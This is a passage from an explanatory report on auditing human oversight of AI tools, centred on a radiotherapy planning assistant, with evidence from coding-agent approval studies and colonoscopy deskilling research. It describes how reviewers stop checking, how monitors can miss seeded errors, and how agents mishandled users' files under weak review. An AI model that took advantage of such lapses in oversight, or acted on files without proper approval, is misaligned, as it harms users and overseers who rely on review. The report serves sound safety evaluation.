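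The Radiation Planning Assistant could supply some of this automatically, since it already compares each clinic's final plan with the one it originally produced. But clinics should also test the record's accuracy, because the software bug described earlier hid deleted slices, so a count of edits from that version would have been too low.

A monitoring system can produce many findings and still miss important errors. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents that an early-stage AI auditing system then processed. Their monitors produced more than 10,000 findings, and automatic rules sent the 243 most serious to people. But the monitors could not distinguish the documents with planted errors from the clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together masked the difference.

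### Why the correction rate proves little

The easiest figure to collect is the share of outputs that reviewers correct. It equals the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch, so very different systems can produce the same number.

| Per 10,000 plans | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans | 50 | 30 |
| Plans corrected | 30 | 30 |
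| Wrong plans accepted | 20 | 0 |
| Correction rate | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A change in the correction rate is just as ambiguous. If the first clinic's rate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, the tool might be making fewer errors, or its reviewers might be catching 40% of errors instead of 60%.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, their interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. That drop alone could mean that the agent had improved or that users were supervising it less carefully. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks also doubled, which favours the first explanation.

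### Auditing the outputs that reviewers accepted

To tell the two clinics apart, somebody has to recheck a random sample of the plans that reviewers accepted. In the first clinic, 20 of the 9,970 accepted plans are wrong, or about 0.2%. An audit of 1,500 plans would find about three errors there and none in the second clinic. About 5% of the time, the audit would find none in the first clinic either, so 1,500 is roughly the smallest sample that separates the two.

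An estimate based on three errors is still imprecise. The 95% interval for the share of accepted plans that are wrong runs from about 0.04% to 0.6%. With a correction rate of 0.3%, reviewers catch somewhere between 34% and 88% of errors. Auditing 6,000 plans and finding 12 errors would narrow that range to between 46% and 74%.

A clinic that makes 500 plans a year would need three years to accumulate 1,500. It could pool its results with other clinics that use the tool in the same way, or it could audit a larger share of the riskiest cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 outlined patients, 12 of the 13 uncaught errors were in the 100 patients with unusual anatomy, so an audit of those 100 would find 12 errors, while an audit of 100 random patients would probably find one. The clinic would have to weight each group by its true share of patients when calculating an overall rate.

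Wrong margins are much easier to audit. A short program could compare the margins on every order with the clinic's standard without anyone having to measure anything, though a person is still needed to check for bad contours.

The auditor can miss errors as well. If the auditor also catches only 60%, the expected number of errors found falls from three to 1.8, and the auditor finds nothing about one time in six. The auditor will find even fewer if they overlook the same things as the reviewer. For findings that matter most to safety, Stein recommends a checker who forms a judgement before seeing the AI's output. For a contour audit, that would mean outlining the organ first and then comparing the outline with the AI's.

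### Whether unaided skill fades

Reviewers who rarely do the work themselves may lose the skill they need to judge it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen while doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate on days when the AI was off was 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

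This was an observational study, so the AI may not have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after adjustment for such differences, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that season, time trends and other changes in the patients could still explain it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, although these were too rare for a sensitive comparison.

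A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations beforehand and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but their adjusted detection rate afterwards was about the same as before. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, also calls the evidence reassuring.

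The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by between 11% and 47%. For the experienced Norwegians, the interval for the odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so both results are consistent with a modest fall. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which may be the easiest to miss. Neither study had a comparison group that never used AI.

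*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. The letter's advice is sensible for radiotherapy whichever study is right, because planners need to stay in practice to replace the plans they reject.

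### Whether scrutiny falls as trust grows

Reviewers can stop checking a system's output even if they still have the skill to do it. Stein describes "learned carelessness", in which people find that checking a reliable system is almost always a waste of time. The system's worst failures may then come after they have stopped checking.

Coding agents provide the largest set of field data. In early 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

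That may be right, but these figures are observational. The people who reached 750 sessions may have trusted the tool more from the start, and some were just changing a default setting they disliked. Interruptions are also a poor measure of errors caught. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

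Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A separate Anthropic engineering article puts the approval rate at 93%. Like a correction rate, a high approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully users review requests, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe.

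Anthropic ran a seeded-error test. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

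Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may take more care with their own files than with a test project. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, which could explain the decline within sessions. Still, a miss rate of 86% is far too high for the setting alone to explain. The 10% miss rate that engineers allow for alarm responses should not apply to a request that appears before every routine action, because such a request does not work like an alarm.

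In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and becoming less careful over time. The study suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. These reports show how review fails, but they don't measure how often it does. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

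### When to redo the assessment

A clinic should decide in advance which events will reopen its assessment, since it will seldom feel like a good moment.

| Trigger | Example | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model or the screens | The order form gains default margins | The error rate, and tests of any check the change affects |
| New users or patients | A clinic without a physicist starts using the tool | Every score that assumed a physicist's review |
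| An incident outside the listed failures | A patient is booked for external and internal radiotherapy on the same day | The search for failures around that step |
| A miss rate above the one claimed | Reviewers miss three of ten seeded errors after the team claimed 10% | The credit for oversight, and every rating that used it |
| A change in the work | The time per review halves | The time budget and the miss rate |

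Risk estimates need to be reviewed even when a change improves the system. The new default margins planned for the Radiation Planning Assistant should prevent most typing errors, but an incorrect default would affect every patient until somebody noticed. The tool also runs on the web, which Court and colleagues list as an advantage because updates reach users without local installation. A clinic could therefore start using a new version without doing anything, so it should ask for notice of each update.

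Small changes don't justify repeating the whole assessment. Pan and colleagues suggest treating each software or policy change as a repair and comparing the failure rate before and after it.

Users of the failure database built by Sarchosoglou and colleagues suggested the booking error. Adding a row for it to the worksheet is not enough, because a team that overlooked one scheduling failure may have overlooked others.

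The trigger for the miss rate has to allow for chance. Suppose a clinic seeds ten errors each quarter and reopens the assessment if reviewers miss three or more. Reviewers who miss 10% of errors on average would set off the trigger in about 7% of quarters, while those who miss 40% would set it off in 83%.

### How missing reports can confirm a bad assessment

Suppose the team in the earlier event tree example had believed that reviewers miss only 4% of wrong margins. It would have predicted that two patients a year are treated with the wrong margin, when the true number is 20. If staff discover and report one in ten of those 20 cases, the clinic receives two reports a year, as predicted. The assessment looks accurate because its underestimate and the underreporting cancel out.

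If a team records each year without reports as "no failures" in a Bayesian update, its estimate of the failure rate will fall with each such year, even though the team has learned only that nobody filed a report. The update should count only cases that somebody checked.

Under-reporting is especially likely for errors that get past human oversight, because the people who would report them are often the people who missed them. If an audit finds three wrong plans and none of them is in the incident system, the lack of reports is weak evidence that errors are rare. If the clinic then improves its reporting, managers should expect recorded incidents to rise, and the rise alone does not show that safety has declined.

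### What continued testing costs

Ten seeded plans a quarter would add 8% to the reviewing work of a clinic that makes 500 plans a year. At 15 minutes each, they would take ten hours a year. An audit of 1,500 plans at ten minutes each would take 250 hours.

The seeded test measures reviewers much more efficiently. If reviewers missed 16 of the year's 40 seeded errors, the 95% interval for their miss rate would run from 25% to 57%, assuming independent trials, compared with 12% to 66% from the audit described earlier. But seeded errors can't show how often the tool is wrong, and they cover only the failures that somebody thought to plant, so a clinic still needs some auditing, even if it can manage only a small or targeted sample.

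Besides taking time, fake plans could make reviewers less careful if the clinic adds them to a full day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of coding agents, argues that each request for review uses up attention and pushes people towards approving without thought, so a policy that requires more reviews can be less safe. The clinic should set aside time for the fake plans, and stop using them if reviews of real plans become shorter.

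Staff may also feel that managers are trying to catch them out, and become less willing to report their own near misses, which are another source of information for the clinic. The clinic can reduce that risk by announcing the programme, giving people their results privately, and treating a miss first as a reason to check the screen, the instructions and the workload.

On balance, regular tests are worth the effort wherever a risk rating depends on a reviewer, because no other practical record shows the miss rate directly. They don't have to continue indefinitely. After its test, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for many users, while still advising people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Similarly, a clinic that moves its margin check into software can stop seeding wrong margins into its physicists' work and test the software with them instead.
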